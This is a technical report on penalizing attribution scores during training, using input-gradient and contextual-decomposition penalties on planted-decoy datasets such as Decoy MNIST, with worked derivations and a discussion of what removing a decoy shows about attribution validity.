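# Penalizing Attributions on Planted Decoys: What Removing a Decoy Shows About the Attribution Method

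## Attribution methods, shortcuts and planted decoys

Explanation regularization discourages a machine-learning model, during training, from using features its designers know to be irrelevant. It depends on an attribution method, which scores how much each input feature mattered to a prediction. Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures the model's errors, and explanation regularization adds a term to the loss that grows when an irrelevant feature gets a high score. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a version for neural networks that several groups have since modified, and tested it on handwritten digits with a misleading gray square in one corner. The network misread nearly half of the test images without the extra term, but with it did as well as the same design did on digits without squares. Researchers sometimes take such a success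 as evidence that the attribution method describes the model correctly.

### What an attribution is

An attribution is a score for an input feature, such as a pixel or a word, meant to show how much that feature mattered to a model's prediction. For an image, the scores form a heat map. People want these scores because a trained network has no readable rule. It is a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and a person learns almost nothing by inspecting them one by one.

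The simplest attribution for a neural network is the input gradient. Suppose a network $f$ turns an image $x$ into a list of probabilities $\hat{y} = f(x)$, one for each class $k$. The input gradient for pixel $d$ is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}_k}{\partial x_d},$$

the rate at which the probability of class $k$ changes as pixel $d$ gets slightly brighter. A large value, positive or negative, marks a pixel whose alteration would move the prediction. For a small change $\delta$ to the whole image, the new probability is roughly the old one plus $\sum_d \delta_d \, \partial \hat{y}_k / \partial x_d$, which is why Ross and colleagues call the gradient a first-order description of the model near $x$.

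An input gradient describes the model only near the input, so it can be small even for a feature that the prediction depends on. For example, a model with a single feature $x$ and output $1/(1+e^{-10x})$ gives a probability of 0.99995 at $x = 1$, where the gradient is only about 0.0005. Moving $x$ to $-1$ lowers the probability to 0.00005. The prediction depends entirely on this feature, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is almost zero. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, where the model is confident, and that other methods then capture importance better.

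Three other attribution methods recur in the literature on decoys. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) repeatedly alters parts of the input, records the predictions, and fits a linear model whose weights serve as the scores. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps inside a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image), weights each by the gradient of the class score, and adds them into a coarse heat map. Integrated gradients accumulates the input gradient along a straight path from a reference input, often a black image, to the actual input.

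### Why attributions are hard to check

An attribution should match the model's reliance on a feature, which is how much the output changes when the feature changes. Nobody knows in advance which features a trained network relies on. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) gives this lack of ground truth as the reason quantitative evaluation has remained difficult.

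Human judgment is a poor substitute for a known correct attribution. If a classifier recognizes a bird and the heat map highlights the branches behind it, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model uses the branches. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that, for photographs in general, outlining the object does not produce a correct attribution to compare against, since the model may also use the background.

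Another option is to alter the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure the drop in accuracy. This measures something about the model itself, but it introduces a confound, because an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data and the network may fail for that reason alone. *H-Sets* (2026), which proposes a way of scoring groups of pixels together, therefore avoids plain insertion and deletion of pixels and fills the gaps with noisy interpolated values. Retraining the network after each deletion is an alternative, but it takes a great deal of computation.

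### Shortcuts, and the reason for planting one

The practical worry is shortcut learning, in which a model picks up an incidental correlation in its training data and fails where the correlation no longer holds. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) cites systems that diagnosed pneumonia from hospital tags on chest X-rays. In a widely used collection of skin-lesion photographs, about half of the benign images contain a colorful patch and none of the cancerous ones do. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) reports that an ordinary network trained on these images learned to treat the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. An ordinary test set will not expose the problem, because the patches in it also appear only in benign images.

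Naturally occurring shortcuts are hard to study experimentally, though. Rieger and colleagues also trained a network without the patched images. On patch-free test images, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cancers and false alarms) was 0.59, against 0.56 for the network trained on all the images. The gap is small, and it combines the effect of removing the shortcut with the effect of losing training data, because excluding the patched images also removes half of the benign examples.

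A decoy avoids much of this trouble. It is a feature that the experimenter plants so that it predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. The experimenter knows exactly where the decoy is and what rule connects it to the label. Decoys also work in text. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, put the word "spielberg" in front of every positive film review in a training set and "jonah" in front of every negative one, then inserted one of the two at random into each test review. A model trained in the usual way classified 50.02% of the test reviews correctly, about the same as random guessing.

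Planting a decoy also settles what the mask should be. A mask is a marking, supplied with each training example, of the features the model should ignore. For photographs somebody has to draw it or write a program that finds the offending region, and either can go wrong. With a decoy the program that planted the feature already has the coordinates. (Some methods use the reverse kind of marking: *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes masks that cover the digit, for training that rewards attention to the right region.)

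### Building Decoy MNIST

The standard dataset of this sort is Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 255 for white. In one randomly chosen corner of every image, they painted a 4 by 4 pixel square in a single shade of gray. In the training images, the shade depends on the digit $y$ through the rule $255 - 25y$, so a 0 gets a white square and a 9 gets a nearly black one with shade 30. In the test images, the shade is random. The mask for an image is a grid of 784 entries, with a 1 at each of the square's sixteen pixels and a 0 everywhere else.

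A network trained on these images can classify them correctly by learning the shapes of the digits or by reading which of ten levels of gray fills the square, whichever corner it is in. Both methods work on the training images, but only the first works on the test images. There, a 7 might happen to have a square with a shade near 180, which indicated a 3 during training.

The original experiment used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. It reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy on plain MNIST, but 99.6% and 55% on Decoy MNIST.

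That fall shows, without any attribution, that the network relied on the decoy. If the network's output did not depend on the square, repainting the square could not change any prediction, and the network should do about as well as its counterpart on plain MNIST. It did 41 percentage points worse. Changing a feature and counting the errors is almost the definition of measuring reliance. A test set like this one, in which the decoy carries no information about the label, is a decoy-randomized test.

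Running one network on two test sets avoids a possible objection to the comparison, which involves two networks trained on different images. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) stamps a watermark on every training image of a 6 and builds one test set with the watermark placed the same way and another with it on 20% of the images from all classes. Any difference between the two scores beyond chance must come from the watermark.

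The test has limits that matter for the argument about attributions. Its result is an average over thousands of images, so it does not identify the ones on which the decoy decided the outcome. It can also miss partial reliance. If repainting the square lowers the probability of a 7 from 0.9 to 0.6 and 7 remains the top answer, accuracy does not change, even though the network partly relies on the square. A large drop is therefore good evidence of reliance, but the absence of a drop shows only that any remaining reliance seldom changes the answer. Even when accuracy does drop, reliance may be partial. An accuracy of 55% is far above the 10% that a network reading only the square would get from random shades. Ross and colleagues put this down partly to the decoy rule being less simple, and the digits less complicated, than one might think.

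### Several datasets with one name

Later authors rebuilt Decoy MNIST in different ways. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) stayed close to the original version in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, a study of training in which users correct a model's attributions. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) kept the shade rule but put a square in all four corners. Heo and colleagues changed the most, using a decoy that fills half of the image and swaps sides with the digit at random. In their test images, the decoy always corresponds to a digit other than the one shown.

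| Version | Decoy | Network | Test accuracy without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 4 by 4 square, one random corner | Fully connected, two small hidden layers | 55% |
| Rieger and colleagues | Gray patch, one random corner | Standard convolutional network for MNIST | 60.1% |
| Ghitu and colleagues | Small patch, one random corner | Fully connected, one hidden layer of 512 units | 63.9% |
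| *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* | 4 by 4 square in every corner | Bayesian convolutional network | 72.5% |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 4 by 4 square, one random corner | Two convolutional layers | 78.9% |
| Heo and colleagues | Half of the image, on a random side | Fully connected | 15.1% |

Even the versions with a single corner patch range from 55% to 78.9%. The decoy is nearly the same in all of them, so most of the spread probably comes from the networks and how each group trained them. The score a network could have reached without a decoy also varies. It is 96% for Ross and colleagues and 98.8% for Friedrich and colleagues.

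The 15.1% is on a different scale. A network that read only the decoy would still be right about one time in ten with random shades, but never in the version by Heo and colleagues, where the decoy always points to a wrong digit. They made the task harder because all the penalties had done about equally well on the older version. The change greatly affects the rankings. CDEP, a penalty on a different kind of attribution, reaches 97.2% in the experiments of Rieger and colleagues but 14.5% in those of Heo and colleagues.

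Scores from different versions therefore cannot be compared, yet they still appear side by side. *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) lists 52.8% for an unpenalized network, 99.0% for the input-gradient penalty and 97.2% for CDEP. The last two figures are identical to those in the earlier study by Rieger and colleagues, where the unpenalized network scored 60.1%. If they were copied from that study, as seems likely, no single experiment measured the apparent gain of 46 points.

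### Direct and indirect validation

A planted decoy allows two tests of an attribution method, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

In direct validation, the experimenter trains a model, establishes that it relies on the decoy, and then checks whether the attribution highlights the decoy. Ross and colleagues did this for a Decoy MNIST image of a 7 that their network misclassified as a 3. Input gradients and LIME both highlighted the decoy square. The two methods disagreed on another dataset, which joined measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumors. Average test accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the four flower features, so the network was using them. The input gradients were large on those features, but LIME identified one important feature, which came from the tumor records.

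The middle step, establishing that the model relies on the decoy, needs care because a network can reach high accuracy from the original signal and ignore a new feature, even one that predicts the label perfectly. An attribution map that doesn't highlight the decoy would then be correct. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) addresses this by reassigning labels as well as adding a watermark to X-ray images. Reassigning the labels weakens the medical signal, so a model that still predicts well must be using the watermark.

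In indirect validation, the experimenter penalizes the attribution on the masked pixels during training and then measures accuracy on the decoy-randomized test. When Ross and colleagues penalized input gradients inside the squares, test accuracy returned to the level of plain MNIST. The evidence is the accuracy of a model that the attribution helped to train, as a term in the loss, so nobody has to inspect a heat map or compare one with anything the model is known to use.

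The two tests therefore bear on different properties. Training-signal validity means that lowering the attribution on a feature during training also lowers the model's reliance on it. Explanatory validity means that, for a given trained model and input, the attribution correctly identifies the features the model relies on. Removing a decoy is evidence of training-signal validity, at least for that dataset and network, but how much evidence it provides of explanatory validity is an open question.

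## Penalizing input gradients

The penalty that removed the decoy in the original experiment is called RRR, short for "right for the right reasons". Ross and colleagues argue that if an attribution faithfully describes how a model behaves, then constraining the attribution to agree with expert knowledge should also bring the behavior closer to that knowledge. This assumes explanatory validity, at least for input gradients. But the loss contains only one derivative, evaluated at the training images, and a short calculation shows that this derivative can differ from the model's reliance on the decoy.

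### The loss

Suppose there are $N$ training images, each with $D$ pixels, and $K$ classes. Let $y_{nk}$ be 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, let $\hat{y}_{nk}$ be the probability the network gives that class, and let $A_{nd}$ be the mask entry for pixel $d$. The network's parameters are $\theta$. Training minimizes a sum of three terms,

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

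where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters and

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk}, \qquad L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial S_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2, \qquad S_n = \sum_k\log\hat{y}_{nk}.$$

$L_{\text{answers}}$, the "right answers" term, is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier. For each image, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.303.

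The "right reasons" term, $L_{\text{reasons}}$, is new. For each image, the training program adds up the logarithms of all $K$ class probabilities and computes how fast that sum, $S_n$, changes as each pixel gets brighter. It multiplies each rate by the pixel's mask entry, which discards every pixel outside the mask and, on Decoy MNIST, leaves the sixteen pixels of the square. The program then squares the remaining rates, so positive and negative rates both count, and large ones count disproportionately. The number $\lambda_1$ sets the weight of this term against the cross-entropy.

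The last term, weight decay, is a standard addition that keeps the parameters small, which tends to make the network's output vary more smoothly with its input.

Ross and colleagues chose to differentiate the sum of log probabilities for practical reasons. Log probabilities worked better than plain probabilities, and summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone, perhaps because the predicted class switches abruptly at the decision boundary. The sum equals $-K$ times the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniform distribution that gives every class $1/K$, so the penalty measures how fast changing a masked pixel moves the prediction towards or away from uniform. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) uses the cross-entropy form in later experiments.

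An image whose mask is all zeros adds nothing to the penalty, so masks can be missing for part of the training set. With a mask of all ones, the penalty discourages sensitivity to every pixel. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that a penalty of this general kind can improve a network's performance on new data. RRR applies the penalty only to pixels marked as irrelevant.

### Why shrink the irrelevant gradients

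The penalty could also be reversed, by masking the digit and rewarding large gradients there. Ross and colleagues considered this and gave two reasons against it. Many good models should have small gradients on relevant features for inputs far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. For example, the one-feature model described earlier has a tiny gradient at a confident prediction, so requiring a large gradient there would penalize the model for being confident and correct.

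A target of zero is much easier to justify. If a pixel has no effect on the output, its gradient is zero for every image and at every level of confidence. Heo and colleagues point to the same asymmetry when they explain that many later methods penalize only irrelevant features because importance scores on relevant features have no upper bound.

A pixel with no effect always has a zero gradient, but a pixel with a zero gradient at one image may still have an effect.

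Two other design choices matter for decoys. Each image has its own mask, which suits a square that moves from corner to corner. A single mask for all images would treat a pixel as irrelevant in every image or in none. The penalty is also soft, so it discourages the network from using the masked pixels but does not delete them. Ross and colleagues preferred this because even masks drawn by people can be imprecise, and a soft penalty lets the network still rely somewhat on a useful pixel that someone masked by mistake.

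### A two-feature example

A model with two inputs is small enough to differentiate by hand. The calculation below is this report's own derivation from the loss, not a result from Ross and colleagues.

Let $x_1$ be the genuine signal and $x_2$ the decoy. A logistic model gives the first of two classes the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

and gives the second class $1-p$. The slope of $\log p$ with respect to $x_2$ is $(1-p)w_2$, and the slope of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p\,w_2$. The quantity that RRR squares is their sum:

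$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\bigl[\log p + \log(1-p)\bigr] = (1-2p)\,w_2.$$

Now suppose both weights are 2, so the model uses the signal and the decoy equally. We can compare two inputs where the decoy is 1.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $p$ | Penalized quantity, $(1-2p)w_2$ | Slope of $p$ itself, $p(1-p)w_2$ | $p$ after the decoy changes to $-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.47,\ 1)$ | 0.95 | $-1.8$ | 0.095 | 0.26 |
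| $(-1,\ 1)$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The model uses the decoy at both inputs. Reversing the decoy changes the predicted class at the first input and moves the prediction from a probability of 0.5 to near certainty at the second. But the penalized quantity is $-1.8$ at the first input and exactly zero at the second, because $\log p + \log(1-p)$ reaches its maximum at $p = 0.5$, where its slope is zero. This happens when the signal and the decoy favor opposite classes equally strongly, a conflict that is rare in the training data but common on a decoy-randomized test.

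The penalty is therefore a proxy for reliance. After squaring, it is $(1-2p)^2w_2^2$, and training can lower it by shrinking either factor. A smaller $w_2$ reduces the model's reliance on the decoy, but moving $p$ closer to 0.5 only makes the model less confident, and it can go on using the decoy.

The cross-entropy normally blocks that second route. It pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1 on the training images, which keeps $(1-2p)^2$ close to 1, so the practical way to reduce the penalty is to reduce $w_2$. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 for every training image in the first class and both $-1$ for every training image in the second. A model with $w_1 = w_2 = 2$ and a model with $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 = 0$ both give the correct class a probability of 0.98, so they have the same cross-entropy.

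Weight decay favors the model that uses the decoy, because its squared weights sum to $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$, compared with $4^2 = 16$ for the model that ignores it. The gradient penalty reverses this if $\lambda_1$ is large enough relative to $\lambda_2$. Before scaling by $\lambda_1$, the penalty is about 3.7 per training input for the model that uses the decoy and zero for the model that ignores it. On the conflicting input $(-1, 1)$, the model that ignores the decoy gives the first class a probability of 0.02, while the model that uses it gives 0.5. The proxy works in this case, because a loss computed only on inputs where the decoy agrees with the signal selects the model that handles the conflict correctly.

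With more classes there are more ways for the penalized quantity to be zero. If $z_k$ is the raw score of class $k$, from which the network computes its probabilities by the usual softmax formula, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log\hat{y}_k = \sum_k\bigl(1-K\hat{y}_k\bigr)\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}.$$

This vanishes when every probability is $1/K$, as before. It can also vanish when the network is confident. Suppose a network is nearly certain that an image shows a 7, and brightening a decoy pixel raises the score for 3 and lowers the score for 8 by the same amount. The probabilities of 3 and 8 are both close to zero, so their contributions to the sum cancel and the penalty on that pixel is almost zero. Yet a large enough increase in brightness would make 3 the top answer. The formula permits this, but whether it happens often in real networks is an empirical question.

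Later authors do not all penalize the same derivative. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* restates the original formula, while Ghitu and colleagues write RRR with the gradient of $f$, which they define as the network's raw scores. In the two-feature example, the slope of the raw score is $w_2$, so a penalty on it would be equally strong at both inputs and have no blind spot at $p = 0.5$. Results under the name RRR may therefore come from somewhat different penalties.

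### A gradient of a gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how the loss changes with each parameter and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by working backwards through the network from the output.

RRR complicates this because its loss already contains a derivative. To find out how the penalty responds to a weight, the program has to differentiate with respect to the pixels and then differentiate the result with respect to the weight. In the two-feature model, the outcome for $w_2$ is

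$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_2}\Bigl[(1-2p)^2w_2^2\Bigr] = 2(1-2p)^2w_2 \; - \; 4(1-2p)\,p(1-p)\,x_2\,w_2^2.$$

The first part comes from the weight's direct effect on the penalty, and the second from its effect through $p$. At the input with $p = 0.95$, their sum is about 3.9, so gradient descent lowers $w_2$. Both parts are zero at $p = 0.5$, so the penalty on such an image does not change the weight.

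The general technique is called double backpropagation. In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) describes it as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, formed by joining the forward and backward computations. For a network with $L$ layers, he counts $5L - 2$ computationally heavy linear operations in the general case, compared with $2L - 1$ for ordinary training. A network with two hidden layers and an output layer ($L = 3$) therefore needs 13 of these operations instead of 5.

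The most common type of network is built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Its raw scores are therefore made of flat pieces joined at creases, and their slope with respect to the input is constant on each piece and jumps at the creases. Gradient descent can reduce the penalty only if this slope varies with the weights. Etmann shows that it does, so training can proceed. The jumps remain, but averaging the penalty over a batch of images smooths them out.

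The extra computation can be an obstacle for large networks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) penalizes the gradient on all pixels to protect networks against tiny malicious changes. It replaces the second differentiation with a finite difference, which measures how the loss changes over a small step along the gradient. In its experiments, this was considerably more efficient for large networks.

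Input gradients take much less computation than attributions that need repeated trials, even with double backpropagation. Ross and colleagues timed one attribution for a Decoy MNIST image at 0.000045 seconds with input gradients and 1.54 seconds with LIME, on a laptop and without careful optimization. At those speeds, one pass over 60,000 training images would take under three seconds with gradients and more than 25 hours with LIME, and training requires many passes. So speed was a large part of the reason for choosing input gradients, in addition to any belief that they describe the model well.

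### The result on Decoy MNIST

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on the same small network that the decoy had misled, a perceptron in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They set $\lambda_1$ to 1000 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.0001, and trained on batches of 256 images. With a mask for every training image, the penalty raised test accuracy from 55% to 96%, the same as on ordinary MNIST.

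Ross and colleagues used the same weight decay with and without the gradient penalty, so weight decay alone cannot explain the recovery. The test also measures behavior directly, because the square's shade is random and a model that relies on it loses accuracy. Ross concluded that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions". The accuracy supports this to the extent that it shows the square now rarely decides the answer.

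A perceptron on these images can also satisfy the penalty easily, by setting the first-layer weights on the corner pixels to zero. Each hidden unit in that layer has a separate weight for every pixel, and the squares can appear only in the four corners, which together contain 64 pixels. If training reduced the weights on those pixels to zero, the network would lose very little information about the digits, which seldom reach the corners. The gradient on any square would be zero for every possible image and the network would no longer rely on the decoy, so the attribution and the reliance would agree exactly.

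The penalty constrains only the gradients at the training images, so it does not force the corner weights to zero, and test accuracy alone cannot show whether they went to zero. Setting them to zero is also an easy solution specific to this kind of network and decoy. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so its first layer cannot zero out the corners without zeroing out everything else. Decoy MNIST with a perceptron is therefore a favorable setting for a penalty on input gradients.

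Recovery was less complete when Ghitu and colleagues ran RRR on their own version with a wider perceptron. Average accuracy rose from 63.9% to 92.2%, and accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 22.4% to 85.4%. However, the same network reached 97.0% with a stronger penalty that also limits the gradients at nearby inputs. The network plausibly scored lower with RRR because it still relied somewhat on the decoy.

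Ghitu and colleagues also varied the settings for RRR on Decoy MNIST. They found that accuracy fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its best value, but hardly changed with the share of training images that had masks. They suggest that weight decay is either the main source of the improvement in many earlier methods or a necessary part of it. This makes the gradient penalty a less certain explanation for gains in experiments that tuned both the penalty and weight decay, but it does not contradict the comparison by Ross and colleagues, which kept weight decay fixed.

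### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Researchers usually choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by training several networks and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. This fails when the validation images also contain the decoy. A network that uses the square does well on such images, and ignoring the square can only make the task harder. On the training images, the unpenalized network scored 99.6% with decoys and 98% on plain digits. Validation on images with the same squares would probably favor a $\lambda_1$ of zero.

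Ross and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda_1$ without using validation accuracy, by increasing it until the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty have roughly equal magnitudes. When they plotted test accuracy against $\lambda_1$, accuracy was best where the two terms were similar at the start of training, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. The reasoning is that a penalty of comparable size can push training away from solutions that use masked pixels to fit the labels, without outweighing the cross-entropy.

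A value of 1000 satisfied this rule in most of their experiments, but it doesn't carry over to other settings because the size of a gradient depends on the units of the input. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, the same network has gradients 255 times as large, and the squared penalty grows by a factor of about 65,000. The rule adjusts for this because it is based on the relative size of the two terms.

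The evidence for the balance rule comes from a test set in which the decoy was random. Such a test set is seldom available for natural shortcuts, such as the colored patches on skin photographs, so users usually can't confirm that the balanced setting is best there. The rule is a reasonable default in those cases, but the experiments establish it only for datasets where a test set with a random decoy offered a better check.

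Ross and colleagues report that when the penalty is so strong that the cross-entropy becomes negligible, the model does no better than random guessing. The formula for the penalized quantity suggests why. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 for every image has a penalty of exactly zero, so its loss is just the cross-entropy, about 2.3 per image. If $\lambda_1$ is large enough, even small gradients on the masked pixels add more than that to the loss. Training can then reduce the loss by making the network less confident, which the cross-entropy normally prevents.

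Less extreme settings can also go wrong. When the penalty was a few orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy, networks trained on Decoy MNIST with masks derived from an earlier network's gradients behaved erratically. Ross saw a more specific failure in a two-dimensional problem with a network of ten hidden units. Under a very strong gradient penalty, the optimizer began searching for regions of the input space, usually near the edge of the training data, where it could set the gradients to zero. This lowered the attribution without changing the model as the penalty was intended to. A penalty on second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradients change, behaved more sensibly at high strength and produced flatter and wider decision boundaries.

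### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Ross and colleagues note that input gradients vanish far from the decision boundary and are hard to interpret when single features mean nothing to a person, as with individual pixels. In such cases the mask can also be hard to specify, though not for a planted square.

Using log probabilities reduces the problem of vanishing gradients but does not solve it. In the two-feature model, the slope of $p$ approaches zero as the model becomes confident, whereas the penalized quantity approaches $-w_2$ or $w_2$. Ross and colleagues observed the same tendency in small networks, where the gradients of log probabilities were more consistent within each decision region and the gradients of plain probabilities were sharpest near the boundary. The drawback is the blind spot at $p = 0.5$, where the penalized quantity is zero. In a network with ReLUs, the raw scores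 can also be flat with respect to a pixel around a given image. Every version of the gradient is then zero, including the one in the loss, even if a larger change to the pixel would alter the prediction.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients are only first-order, but still call them "necessarily faithful to the model". That is true of infinitesimal changes, because the gradient is the model's slope. For larger changes the approximation can be poor, as the two-feature example shows. At the input with $p = 0.95$, the slope of 0.095 implies that changing the decoy from 1 to $-1$ will lower the probability by 0.19, but the actual drop is 0.69. At the input with $p = 0.5$, the predicted drop is 1.0 and the actual drop is 0.48.

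In Decoy MNIST, the squares for neighboring digits differ by 25 levels of gray, and those for 0 and 9 differ by 225, almost the full range from black to white. Test accuracy falls when a network relies on changes this large, but the penalty directly limits only the response to very small changes. A small gradient at the training images also limits the effect of a large change if the network's output is close to linear in the square's brightness, but it may not if the output is strongly curved.

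## Penalizing contextual decomposition scores

An input gradient describes how a prediction would respond to a slight change in a pixel. Contextual decomposition instead divides the score the network computed into two parts, one credited to a chosen group of features and the other to everything else. Rieger and colleagues penalized the first part during training and named the method CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization). CDEP and RRR both stopped the network from relying on the patch in Decoy MNIST, but on several other datasets one succeeded where the other failed. This raises the question of what we can infer about an attribution method when penalizing its scores fails.

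### Splitting the output layer by layer

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition to score phrases as well as single words in LSTMs, networks that process a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. In the negative phrase "used to be my favorite", the method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the older methods tested rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended the method to convolutional networks.

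As an image passes through the network, the calculation splits each layer's activations into two parts that sum to the original, $\beta$ for the chosen group of pixels and $\gamma$ for the rest. At the input, $\beta$ contains the pixels in the group and $\gamma$ contains the others. At the output, $\beta + \gamma$ equals the raw score of each class, and $\beta$ is the group's attribution.

A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds a constant, the bias $b$. The weights apply to $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately, which gives two weighted inputs, $u = W\beta$ and $v = W\gamma$. The bias belongs to neither, so the method divides it in proportion to their sizes:

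$$\beta_{\text{new}} = u + \frac{|u|}{|u|+|v|}\,b, \qquad \gamma_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{|v|}{|u|+|v|}\,b.$$

At a ReLU, the group gets whatever the unit would output for $\beta$ alone, and $\gamma$ gets the remainder:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\,\beta), \qquad \gamma_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\,\beta+\gamma) - \max(0,\,\beta).$$

Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighboring values, pass on the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ of whichever value was largest.

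In a small example layer, the signal is $x_1 = 1$, the decoy is $x_2 = 1$, and the chosen group is the decoy. Unit A computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 3x_2 - 2)$ and unit B computes $\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - 2x_2 + 3)$.

| Step | A: $\beta$ | A: $\gamma$ | B: $\beta$ | B: $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted inputs | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Share of the bias | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum before the ReLU | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 6 |
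| After the ReLU | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |

In unit A, the decoy supplies three quarters of the weighted input, so contextual decomposition assigns it three quarters of the −2 bias. In unit B, the decoy's part is negative before the ReLU, so it is zero afterwards. If the class score is the sum of the two units, it equals 7, and the method attributes 1.5 of that to the decoy.

This credit can differ from the network's reliance on the decoy. Setting the decoy to 0 lowers unit A from 2 to 0 and raises unit B from 5 to 7, so the class score stays at 7 even though the decoy's credit was 1.5. In a network with only unit B, the decoy would get zero credit, yet setting it to 0 would raise the score from 5 to 7. A penalty on $\beta$ would not correct this, because $\beta$ stays at zero when the decoy's weight changes slightly. In the same network, the raw score's input gradient on the decoy is −2, so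 penalizing that gradient would reduce the weight.

The rules for dividing the bias and the ReLU are also partly a matter of choice. Murdoch and colleagues divided nonlinear functions by averaging each part's effect over the orders in which the parts could be added. For unit B's values of −1 and 6, this gives the decoy −0.5 instead of 0. Singh and colleagues changed the rules because an earlier version performed poorly on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

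The decoy's credit also depends on the other features. If the signal in the example rises from 1 to 3, the decoy's credit in unit A rises from 1.5 to 2, because the decoy now takes a smaller share of the negative bias. The survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) treats dependence on context as a limitation, and *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) proposes sampling different surrounding words to remove it.

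*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) provides some direct evidence that the scores can be accurate. Its experiment used 500 datasets in which a single frequency in the input determined the label, with a small network trained on each. Contextual decomposition failed to rank that frequency first 0.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for integrated gradients. This supports explanatory validity for small networks and one simple kind of rule, provided each network had learned the rule that generated its data.

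### The CDEP loss

For each training image $x_i$, the user chooses one or more groups of features $S$ and a target $e_{i,S}$ for each group's score. Training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_i\sum_c y_{ic}\log\hat{y}_{ic} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_S \bigl\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S}\bigr\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy over classes $c$. The second is the sum of the absolute differences between the scores and their targets, weighted by $\lambda$. For a decoy, the group is the set of masked pixels and the target is zero. Rieger and colleagues also pass the scores through a softmax, which puts them between 0 and 1 and makes them easier to compare with the targets.

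The target score need not be zero. On records of criminal defendants, Rieger and colleagues used the loss to increase the importance of race and its interactions with other features in a network's predictions. The share of innocent Black defendants whom the network marked for incarceration fell from 47% to 39%, with little change in accuracy.

Computing $\beta$ takes about as much work as an ordinary forward pass. The loss contains no derivative, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation and avoids the gradient of a gradient that RRR requires. Users can also freeze a pretrained network's early layers and train only the last few, without computing gradients for the frozen layers.

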